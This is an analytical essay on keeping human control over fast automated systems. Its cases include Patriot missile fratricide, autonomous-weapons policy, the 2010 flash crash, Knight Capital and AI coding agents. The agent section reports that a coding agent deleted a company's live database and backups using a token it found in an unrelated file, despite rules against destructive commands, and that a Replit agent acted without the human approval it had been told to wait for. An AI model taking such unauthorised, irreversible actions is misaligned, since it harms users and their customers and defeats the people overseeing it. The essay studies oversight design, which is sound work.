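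Tracing requires that someone can fairly answer for the outcome, not that anyone be punished. The people who tested Patriot knew that it misclassified targets, but the crews who decided when to fire did not know about the tests, so neither group fully meets this condition.

The commanders who chose the automatic mode are better candidates for responsibility, particularly for the later death. They had time to think about how to use the weapon, and after 23 March they knew that it could mistake a friendly jet for a missile. The safeguard they introduced in response depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in. It is reasonable to ask why they did not switch to semi-automatic mode or at least make the meaning of the order clear.

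White's father, Dennis, seems to have traced responsibility in a similar way. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible", he told The Washington Post. He blamed the Army for failing to warn pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. Riggs reports that a battery in Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

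The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, and the term usually refers to cases where nobody could have foreseen a machine's choices. Patriot's errors were foreseeable. Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automating air defence in 1992, and a senior member of the team that investigated the shootdowns told him years later that it had "predicted everything that happened". An organisation can therefore create a responsibility gap even with a fairly predictable machine, by keeping what it knows from the people who have to act on it, though this kind of gap is easier to close.

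### What happens if someone must approve every shot

After the second shootdown, the Air Force restored human approval by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to obtain permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

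If another missile had come, the soldiers beneath it might have died because of a rule meant to guarantee human control. Their deaths would also have been a failure of tracking, since the weapon was deployed to protect them. The supervision premise includes only the harm of acting without examination, but a system that has to wait for examination may stop serving the purpose people gave it.

The Defense Science Board recommended more "operator oversight and control of major system actions", but not human approval of every action. It recognised that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. Hawley is more pessimistic about oversight, arguing that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them and then stepping in within seconds. He thinks longer training on difficult cases would help, but the Army has not provided enough of it, and crews tend to change jobs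 before they become expert.

A commander can still control when the weapon may fire by itself, because that decision takes minutes or hours and can be revised every day. Automatic mode is reasonable when the enemy is launching hundreds of missiles and friendly aircraft are on the ground. It is not reasonable when missiles are rare and thousands of friendly flights are passing overhead, except perhaps against a target whose speed and path no aircraft could match. The commander's decision is a form of prior authorisation, but tracking, unlike consent alone, requires the authorisation to lapse when the facts that justified it change.

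### The objection from dignity

Many people would still object to a future weapon that met both conditions and made fewer mistakes than any soldier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven record the view, held by the Holy See and others, that it is wrong in principle for a machine, however advanced, to control whether a human being lives or dies.

The usual explanation appeals to human dignity. On this view, killing a person is so serious that it can be justified only if someone recognises the victim as a person and judges the killing necessary. A machine can match measurements to a category, but it cannot understand what it is taking away or decide to show mercy. Its victim is therefore treated as an object, even if a human soldier would also have fired. Better accuracy does not answer this objection, because the objection is to how the decision is made.

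Ordinary warfare often fails the same test. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider the people there as individuals, and neither does a pilot who bombs a bridge at night. If dignity requires individual attention, these attacks violate it too. Defenders of the objection can accept this or reply that the artillery crew could at least have refused. The second answer is more plausible, but the crew's ability to refuse protects the victim only if they know enough to have a reason for refusing.

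A more limited reply is that defending against missiles differs from choosing human targets. A ballistic missile has no dignity, so a machine that destroys one without human approval does not treat a person as an object. I find no equally simple defence of a weapon that searches a street for men of fighting age.

The Tornado and the F/A-18 complicate this reply, because Patriot was being used against missiles both times and still killed three people. Their deaths look more like the result of carelessness than of a machine deciding to kill a person, so the dignity objection may not apply to them directly. But a weapon that is exempt from the objection because it fires only at objects must be able to tell which objects have people inside, so accuracy matters here after all.

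In *Autonomised Harming*, the philosopher Linda Eggert points out that theories of permissible harm rely on rights and duties, which artificial agents do not have, and asks how this affects what people may delegate to them. A machine that spares a civilian is not fulfilling a duty, as a soldier would be. If that is right, people who delegate a task to a machine keep the duty not to kill the wrong person, and they need good grounds for believing that the machine will act as their own duties require. Patriot's commanders lacked such grounds after the first shootdown.

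### American rules for urgent defence

American policy already treats urgent defence as a special case. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally have to review a new autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before it is fielded. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The exemption covers only weapons that select equipment, not people, as targets.

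This follows the distinction between missiles and human targets and has the same weakness, because a jet is equipment with people in it. The exemption also assumes that operators can supervise. Hawley says that air defence units have long had to maintain "positive human control", but that nobody has clearly defined it and officials may consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Tracking and tracing would be stricter, because they require evidence that the operators know when the system is likely to be wrong.

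The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic are in a dispute over who may set such limits. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the company refused when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded in February 2026 that it accept "all lawful uses". In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

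Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering seeking further review.

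The appeals court ruled on whether the department could exclude a supplier, not on how much control people should have over weapons. Tracing partly supports each side. Anthropic's engineers probably know more than any officer about how their models fail, and the Patriot case shows what can happen when such knowledge doesn't reach the people who use a weapon. But the department decides when to use force and must answer to the public for it, which a private company does not. A contract that required the supplier to disclose known failures and the department to test for them would address the problem more directly than letting either side decide alone.

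### The talks at the United Nations

Permitting "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits, and states have not agreed on what the law should require for autonomous weapons. They have discussed the issue for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

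The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

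If a treaty used this phrase without defining it, each military could decide for itself that it complied, as happened with "positive human control". If the treaty required a person to approve every launch, it would rule out the defence against ballistic missiles that Patriot provided in 2003. Negotiators could avoid both problems by treating weapons that intercept missiles separately from those that select people as targets, and by requiring states to show where and when a weapon may fire automatically, what its operators know about its errors, and which commander is responsible for that decision.

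The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether to make it binding only after that.

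## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American stock prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour while programs belonging to many different firms traded with one another. Each firm governed only its own program, and nobody could take the whole market out of automatic mode the way a commander can with a Patriot battery. The crash is therefore a good test of the proposal that people can keep their autonomy collectively, through rules that bind every fast system at once. It also bears on the speed premise, because much of the speed in these markets comes from competition between the firms.

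### From a sell order to a five-second halt

Two American regulators investigated together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account of what happened, in New York time:

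1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however soon that finished the job.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who bought cheap futures and immediately sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
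3. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of what they had been that morning.
4. At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.
5. Many individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had stood at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

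The program sold a fixed share of the trading volume, but volume was a flawed measure of how much the market could absorb. A busy market can usually absorb more, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders begin reselling to one another and the volume triples, the program sells 2,700, although nobody new has arrived who wants to own them. A minimum price would have interrupted this loop, but the fund had not set one.

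### Sixteen accounts that behaved normally

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. In the three days before the crash, the High Frequency Traders accounted for about 34 per cent of the volume. The researchers then compared how each group's holdings changed as prices changed, second by second.

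This relationship was different during the crash for the Market Makers but did not change significantly for the High Frequency Traders as prices fell. The fastest programs apparently traded as they did on ordinary days, which included keeping their holdings small. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, while longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other investors wanted to buy. Shortly before the halt, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices dropped significantly further. Kirilenko and colleagues measured correlations and do not claim that any group caused the fall, but their results make it hard to blame a malfunction.

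Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' explanation had not convinced everyone in the business. Themis Trading, a brokerage, argued that a market should be able to absorb a seller who takes only 9 per cent of the volume. It blamed the "hot potato" trading among high-frequency firms, which traded 140,000 E-minis between 2:41 and 2:44. In 2015 American authorities also accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and of helping to unbalance the market that day. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year.

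These explanations are compatible. A large sale, false orders and fast reselling could each have made the others more harmful, at a time when traders were already nervous about European debt. As the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010), there was "no one culprit". The dispute matters more for dividing the blame than for autonomy, because even Sarao, on the worst view of him, did not control how the other programs responded.

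### A result that nobody chose

The participants' instructions were mostly sensible on their own. The fund wanted protection from falling prices. The high-frequency firms wanted to avoid holding large positions for long, which is prudent for a firm with limited capital. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, under which a broker sells a share if it drops to a chosen price. Together these instructions produced sales at prices that none of the sellers would have accepted if asked.

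The stop-loss orders are the clearest example of what went wrong. They are a simple form of prior authorisation, and investors could take as long as they wanted to consider them. But an investor who asks to sell at $40 probably expects to get close to $40, and many sold when there were hardly any buyers left. Their brokers' systems followed the instruction correctly. The investors had consented to a rule without knowing how many other people's rules would operate at the same moment, and they could not have learned this by thinking about their own affairs.

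This makes the crash harder to govern than the Patriot shootdowns. An investigator looking for someone who understood the system and can answer for it will find people at every firm who each understood only one part. Inspecting the programs separately before that day might have revealed the fund's missing price limit, but it would not have shown how the market would behave, because that depended on how the programs reacted to each other.

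After the crash, the exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. People can reverse a sale, unlike a missile launch, so they can sometimes examine a fast decision after it takes effect and still prevent most of the harm. But the exchanges had to set a threshold for cancelling trades. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reported that Nasdaq would cancel trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price, so an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below it apparently could not get the sale cancelled.

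### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Two years later one firm, Knight Capital, did lose control of its own trading system. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, in July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

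Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. As a result, when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

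Knight's staff had far more time than a Patriot crew. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not tell where it came from. Their screen did not show the limits they were supposed to enforce. Staff then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

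Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, but they did not know what was wrong and had no instructions about when to disconnect it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit depended on someone noticing that it had been exceeded. If the positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic control tied to that limit could have acted within the first second.

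Responsibility is easy to assign in the Knight case. The SEC found that a check by a second technician could have prevented the whole event, and that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Better management would have protected Knight and the people trading with it, but no firm could have prevented the 2010 crash just by managing its own accounts better.

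### Limits, kill switches and halts

A firm using pre-trade limits decides how much it is willing to risk and what order prices and sizes would be unreasonable. Before a new order reaches the market, the firm's software checks it, together with the orders already outstanding, against these limits and blocks it if it would exceed them. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the rule that Knight later broke, which requires such controls and an annual certification by the chief executive.

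These limits apply, at the machine's speed, a judgement that people made earlier, when they had time to think. This gives them a great advantage over Knight's monitoring screen. But nobody judges the particular case when a limit is applied, and the limits would probably have done little about the 2010 crash, because the fund meant to sell 75,000 contracts and the high-frequency traders' holdings were small.

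A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018. If a person operates it, they have to recognise that something is wrong, and Knight's staff might have hesitated over a switch just as they hesitated over the router. Software can operate it without anyone recognising the problem, but the switch is then another limit. Either way, it stops the trading but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought.

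A firm that uses a kill switch to stop trading in a crash protects itself by withdrawing its offers to buy. If many firms do this at once, sellers find even fewer buyers and the price falls faster. Kill switches can therefore give each firm more control over its own program but leave firms as a group with less control over the market, so something has to coordinate their use.

The exchange's halt did this for the E-mini. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it worked as follows:

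1. The software checked whether a chain of stop orders was about to push the price outside a permitted range of 6 index points in either direction.
2. If so, it suspended all trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.
3. It then held an auction, like the one that opens each trading day, to find a price for the waiting orders.
4. Ordinary trading resumed from that price.

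The five-second halt gave traders time to cancel or place an order, and some may have done so, but it was too short for them to find out why the market had lost its buyers. It more likely helped by letting programs submit new offers to buy before any more sales went through, so it probably restored order with little human judgement involved. That the halt helped at all is an inference from one event, and prices might have recovered at about the same time without it.

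Events in the stock market suggest that a halt has to cover every exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares, but CME Group points out that orders went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers. Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so sellers could not trade that contract elsewhere during its halt.

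Regulators drew this lesson quickly. Under a pilot scheme in 2010, all the major exchanges stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. A more elaborate rule replaced the scheme in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day and again at 13 per cent, and closes the market for the day at 20 per cent. This market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

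Fifteen minutes is enough for people to read the news, telephone each other and change their programs' instructions. These longer halts therefore return some decisions to people, although the decision to halt is itself automatic. Halts can also cause problems, as on 24 August 2015, when the share-by-share rule paused trading more than 1,200 times and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

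The thresholds also miss some cases where a person's judgement would help. On 7 April 2025, a false report that the White House was considering a pause in new tariffs sent American share prices up sharply. They fell back within minutes when the White House denied it. The market-wide halt responds only to falls. A trader who telephoned the White House before buying would have avoided the mistake, but would have missed the rise if the report had been true.

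Collective rules seem to preserve a kind of self-government. People have time to debate and decide in advance what to allow in the market, and they can revise the rules after a crash. This is much closer to giving oneself a law than letting each firm decide for itself. But the people who write the rules are mostly regulators, exchanges and large firms. A saver whose pension fund owns shares does have a say, but only a remote one, through the government she votes for.

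### Why trading became so fast

All these remedies take the speed of trading as given, but people sometimes choose that speed without needing it, as the mutual fund did. The regulators found that the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. On 6 May it took about twenty minutes. A person could have supervised a five-hour sale, or at least stopped it when buyers began to disappear.

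High-frequency traders have a better reason for speed, because slow traders lose money to fast ones. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchange rules create this pressure. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one at a time. Even if several firms learn something at the same instant and have equally good equipment, the exchange processes one firm's order first, and that firm takes all the profit.

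Suppose a firm offers to sell 100 shares at $10.01, and public news then raises their value to $10.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer while four equally fast rivals try to accept it, so it succeeds one time in five. Otherwise a rival buys the shares for $9 less than they are worth. The firm therefore loses an average of $7.20 each time such news arrives, which it recovers by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, including ordinary investors. The race also gives all five firms a reason to buy a faster cable.

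Budish and his colleagues propose that exchanges hold an auction at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and trade them at a single price. In the example, the firm would normally have time to cancel its offer. If it were too slow, the four rivals would have to outbid each other. Suppose they bid $10.05, $10.07, $10.08 and $10.09 for 100 shares each. Exactly one buyer remains for the 100 shares on sale only if the price is above $10.08 and no higher than $10.09. The slow firm would therefore receive at least $10.08 a share instead of $10.01, and the winner would gain at most 2 cents a share instead of 9.

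The auction also makes tiny speed advantages nearly worthless. A firm that is 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rival benefits only if the news arrives so late in the interval that its order makes the auction and the rival's does not. In an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that happens about one time in 20,000.

### How much the race costs

These races are hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the losers. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Among Britain's hundred largest companies, the average share had about 537 races a day, and races made up 22 per cent of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, while a person needs at least 25,000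 times as long to tap a screen. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimated that the prizes across the world's stock markets came to about $5 billion a year. They also estimated that removing the races would cut investors' cost of trading immediately by about 17 per cent, since the races cost about 0.0053 per cent of the value of other trades and the total cost was just over 0.03 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from a model, and nobody has confirmed it by changing the London exchange's rules.

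The London data suggest that latency arbitrage, in which a firm profits by reacting first to public news, is widespread, though it costs any one investor little, about 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. The high-frequency trading industry disagrees, and Aquilina and colleagues quote one of its lobbyists, Bill Harts, as saying that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth".

The industry's better defence is that electronic trading has made markets cheaper for everyone. Aquilina and his colleagues accept this, but note that most of the savings seem to date from the 1990s and early 2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. High-frequency firms also provide liquidity by standing ready to buy or sell when someone else wants to trade. In the London races, the six most active firms did about 80 per cent of the taking but provided only 42 per cent of the offers taken. Kirilenko and colleagues found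 a similar pattern in the E-mini, where the High Frequency Traders made 34 per cent of purchases from standing offers overall, but 58 per cent just before the price rose.

Batch auctions might make crashes less likely too. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the CFTC that more standing orders would make markets less vulnerable to small flash crashes, and that continuous trading rests on the false assumption that computers are infinitely fast. The E-mini's recovery after its reopening auction fits this argument, though a large enough seller could still exhaust the buyers in a series of auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, so the method is workable, but the exchange then switched to continuous trading.

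Auctions every tenth of a second would show that the last few microseconds of speed are unnecessary, but they would still be far too quick for a person to supervise. Auctions every ten minutes would leave time for human judgement, but an investor who needed to sell would have to wait without knowing the price, and a firm holding shares in one market could not quickly offset the risk in another. How fast trading needs to be therefore depends on whose needs count, since savers who will keep their shares for years can probably wait ten minutes.

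No firm can act on that conclusion alone, because it would lose its races to faster firms. Exchanges have little reason to act either. They make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees, according to a summary of a talk by Budish published by the investment firm a16z crypto. Slowing the market would need a rule that applied to all exchanges, as the halts did.

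## AI agents that act without approval of each step

A trading firm that slows down when its rivals don't will lose races to them, but someone who uses an AI agent can usually make it wait for approval before each step. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many users don't require approval for every step. Some philosophers think people can still keep their autonomy if they set an agenda for the agent in advance and inspect what it did afterwards. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 illustrates a problem for this proposal.

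### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted the next day. The AI Incident Database's page *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. According to Crane, this is what happened:

1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software that developers use for testing.
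2. It ran into a login credential that did not match. Nobody told it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. The token also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
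5. The volume held the live customer data as well as its backups, and both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had further backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane that weekend.

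Crane complained that every Railway token gave full control of an account. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He adds that Railway's website delayed volume deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

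The agent had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied with a rule against destructive commands and a claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its behaviour. The evidence for the rule is stronger, because Crane confirms that it matched the instructions he and Cursor had given.

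A similar accident had happened earlier. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction not to proceed without human approval. In both cases, the instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing stopped the agent from violating it.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it. But the volume did not need to be deleted at all, and the agent could have waited until Monday for an answer. The one action that mattered did not have to happen faster than humans could supervise it.

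### Why approving every step fails

It might seem that agents should simply ask before they do anything. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour and a person needs 90 seconds to examine each one. The review then takes

60 × 90 = 5,400 seconds, or 90 minutes,

for every hour of the agent's work. The person's review capacity is only 40 actions an hour, so an eight-hour day of agent work would need twelve hours of review. If the agent waits for each answer, an hour of work takes two and a half hours, and the person might have finished sooner without it. Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem, as it would for the benefits claims, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an agent.

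In practice, people keep up with an agent's requests by not looking at them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they seem to think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

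Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may well be more careful at work. Even if they refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

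In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The check cannot satisfy the supervision premise, because no responsible person examines the action. It also missed about one in nine dangerous commands. Still, the experiment suggests that an automated check can protect people better than requiring a person's approval.

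Knowing that agents can cause harm doesn't seem to make people check their actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43 per cent among those who had not, a difference that remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, it was still 61 per cent. Reading the code would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the deletion was a command and need not have left any trace in the code.

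Other figures suggest that experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. In an Anthropic study that Blockchain News summarises, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that they tended to step in when something looked unusual. They may also have been giving their agents harder tasks. Interrupting helps only when users have time to notice a problem, which nine seconds rarely allows.

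### How overseeing agents can make people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know the work well enough to recognise an agent's mistakes, but people keep that knowledge by doing the work, which the agent now does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare occasions when it fails.

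They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may teach agents to write plans that way, which would make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on early research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while a person supervising an agent authorises actions in the middle of a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot get better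 at authorising such actions.

Some of the proposed remedies would help even if people's skills are less fragile than feared. Organisations could have people regularly do the task without AI, enforce breaks, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Agents could group related actions for review and request approval only for consequential steps. Under most of these remedies, people would make fewer decisions but make them more carefully, so someone has to decide in advance which decisions need a person.

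### Delegating without giving up autonomy

The philosopher Carina Prunkl argues in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* that an agent acting without approval does not necessarily leave its user with less control over her own affairs. Besides authenticity, she takes personal autonomy to require agency, which means that people can act on their values and have meaningful options. A machine that acts without direction need not affect either.

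Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Sarah does not know what he will buy, but she keeps her autonomy because nobody forced her to ask him and nobody will force her to eat what he brings. Prunkl concludes that delegating a task, whether to a person or an AI system, is compatible with autonomy as long as it is voluntary and informed.

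Sarah might have no time to shop and so no real choice about asking John. Prunkl answers that everyone depends on other people, and on technologies such as electricity, so autonomy cannot mean independence. She judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. She accepts that automated loan decisions can close off important options for applicants, and that recommendation systems can manipulate people into spending more time online than they would approve of. But she attributes these harms to how people use the systems, not to the systems running by themselves.

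This answers the personal-autonomy version of the argument about fast systems, at least for ordinary tasks. Sarah governs her shopping by deciding who does it and on what terms, and she doesn't need to inspect each item before John pays. But her permission covers only what she asked for, so it wouldn't extend to John finding her bank card in a drawer and using it to close her account.

Crane's case resembles the bank card more than the groceries. He used the agent voluntarily, but he did not know what the token in his files could do, so he was not well informed about the risk. His customers had not delegated anything to the agent, and most of them probably did not know it existed. Prunkl's argument shows that delegation can be an exercise of autonomy, but it does not settle how to make the terms clear enough for an agent that will meet situations nobody has described to it.

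### Setting the agenda

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap. They start from the tracking condition and ask which human reasons an agent should respond to. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as a reason to brake now or to decline this meeting. Distal reasons, such as a person's plans, values and duties, are broader and further away in time. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction but still ignore its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

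Approving actions one at a time deals mainly with proximal reasons. An agent can take a hundred steps that each look sensible and still end up somewhere its user would never have chosen. Baum and his colleagues therefore want people to write down their distal reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first if two conflict.
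- **Authorisation boundaries:** which actions, tools and data the agent may use, and under what conditions.
- **Considerations:** the values, duties and institutional rules that should guide the agent where the boundaries do not settle a case.
- **Escalation conditions:** the circumstances in which it must stop and hand the decision back to a person, for example when it is uncertain, the situation is new or the stakes are high.

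The agenda is a form of prior authorisation that the person keeps revising. She specifies it, lets the agent act, inspects the results and changes the agenda before the next round. This makes it less rigid than a Ulysses contract, which binds a person to a decision even when she objects. There is also still some supervision during the task, because the escalation conditions determine when a person has to step in. Claude Code already has a simple condition of this kind. It goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

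A written agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism. Training can make the agent more responsive to the agenda, engineers can build limits into the way it makes decisions, and the surrounding computer system can restrict its actions. The agenda must also be detailed enough to express reasons and exceptions, and a person must be able to read the agent's record and compare it with the agenda. Changes to the agenda must take effect before the agent repeats its mistake.

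### The Secretary Agent

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. If it dealt with 40 items an hour in a 40-hour week, she would need all 40 hours to check the 1,600 items at 90 seconds each.

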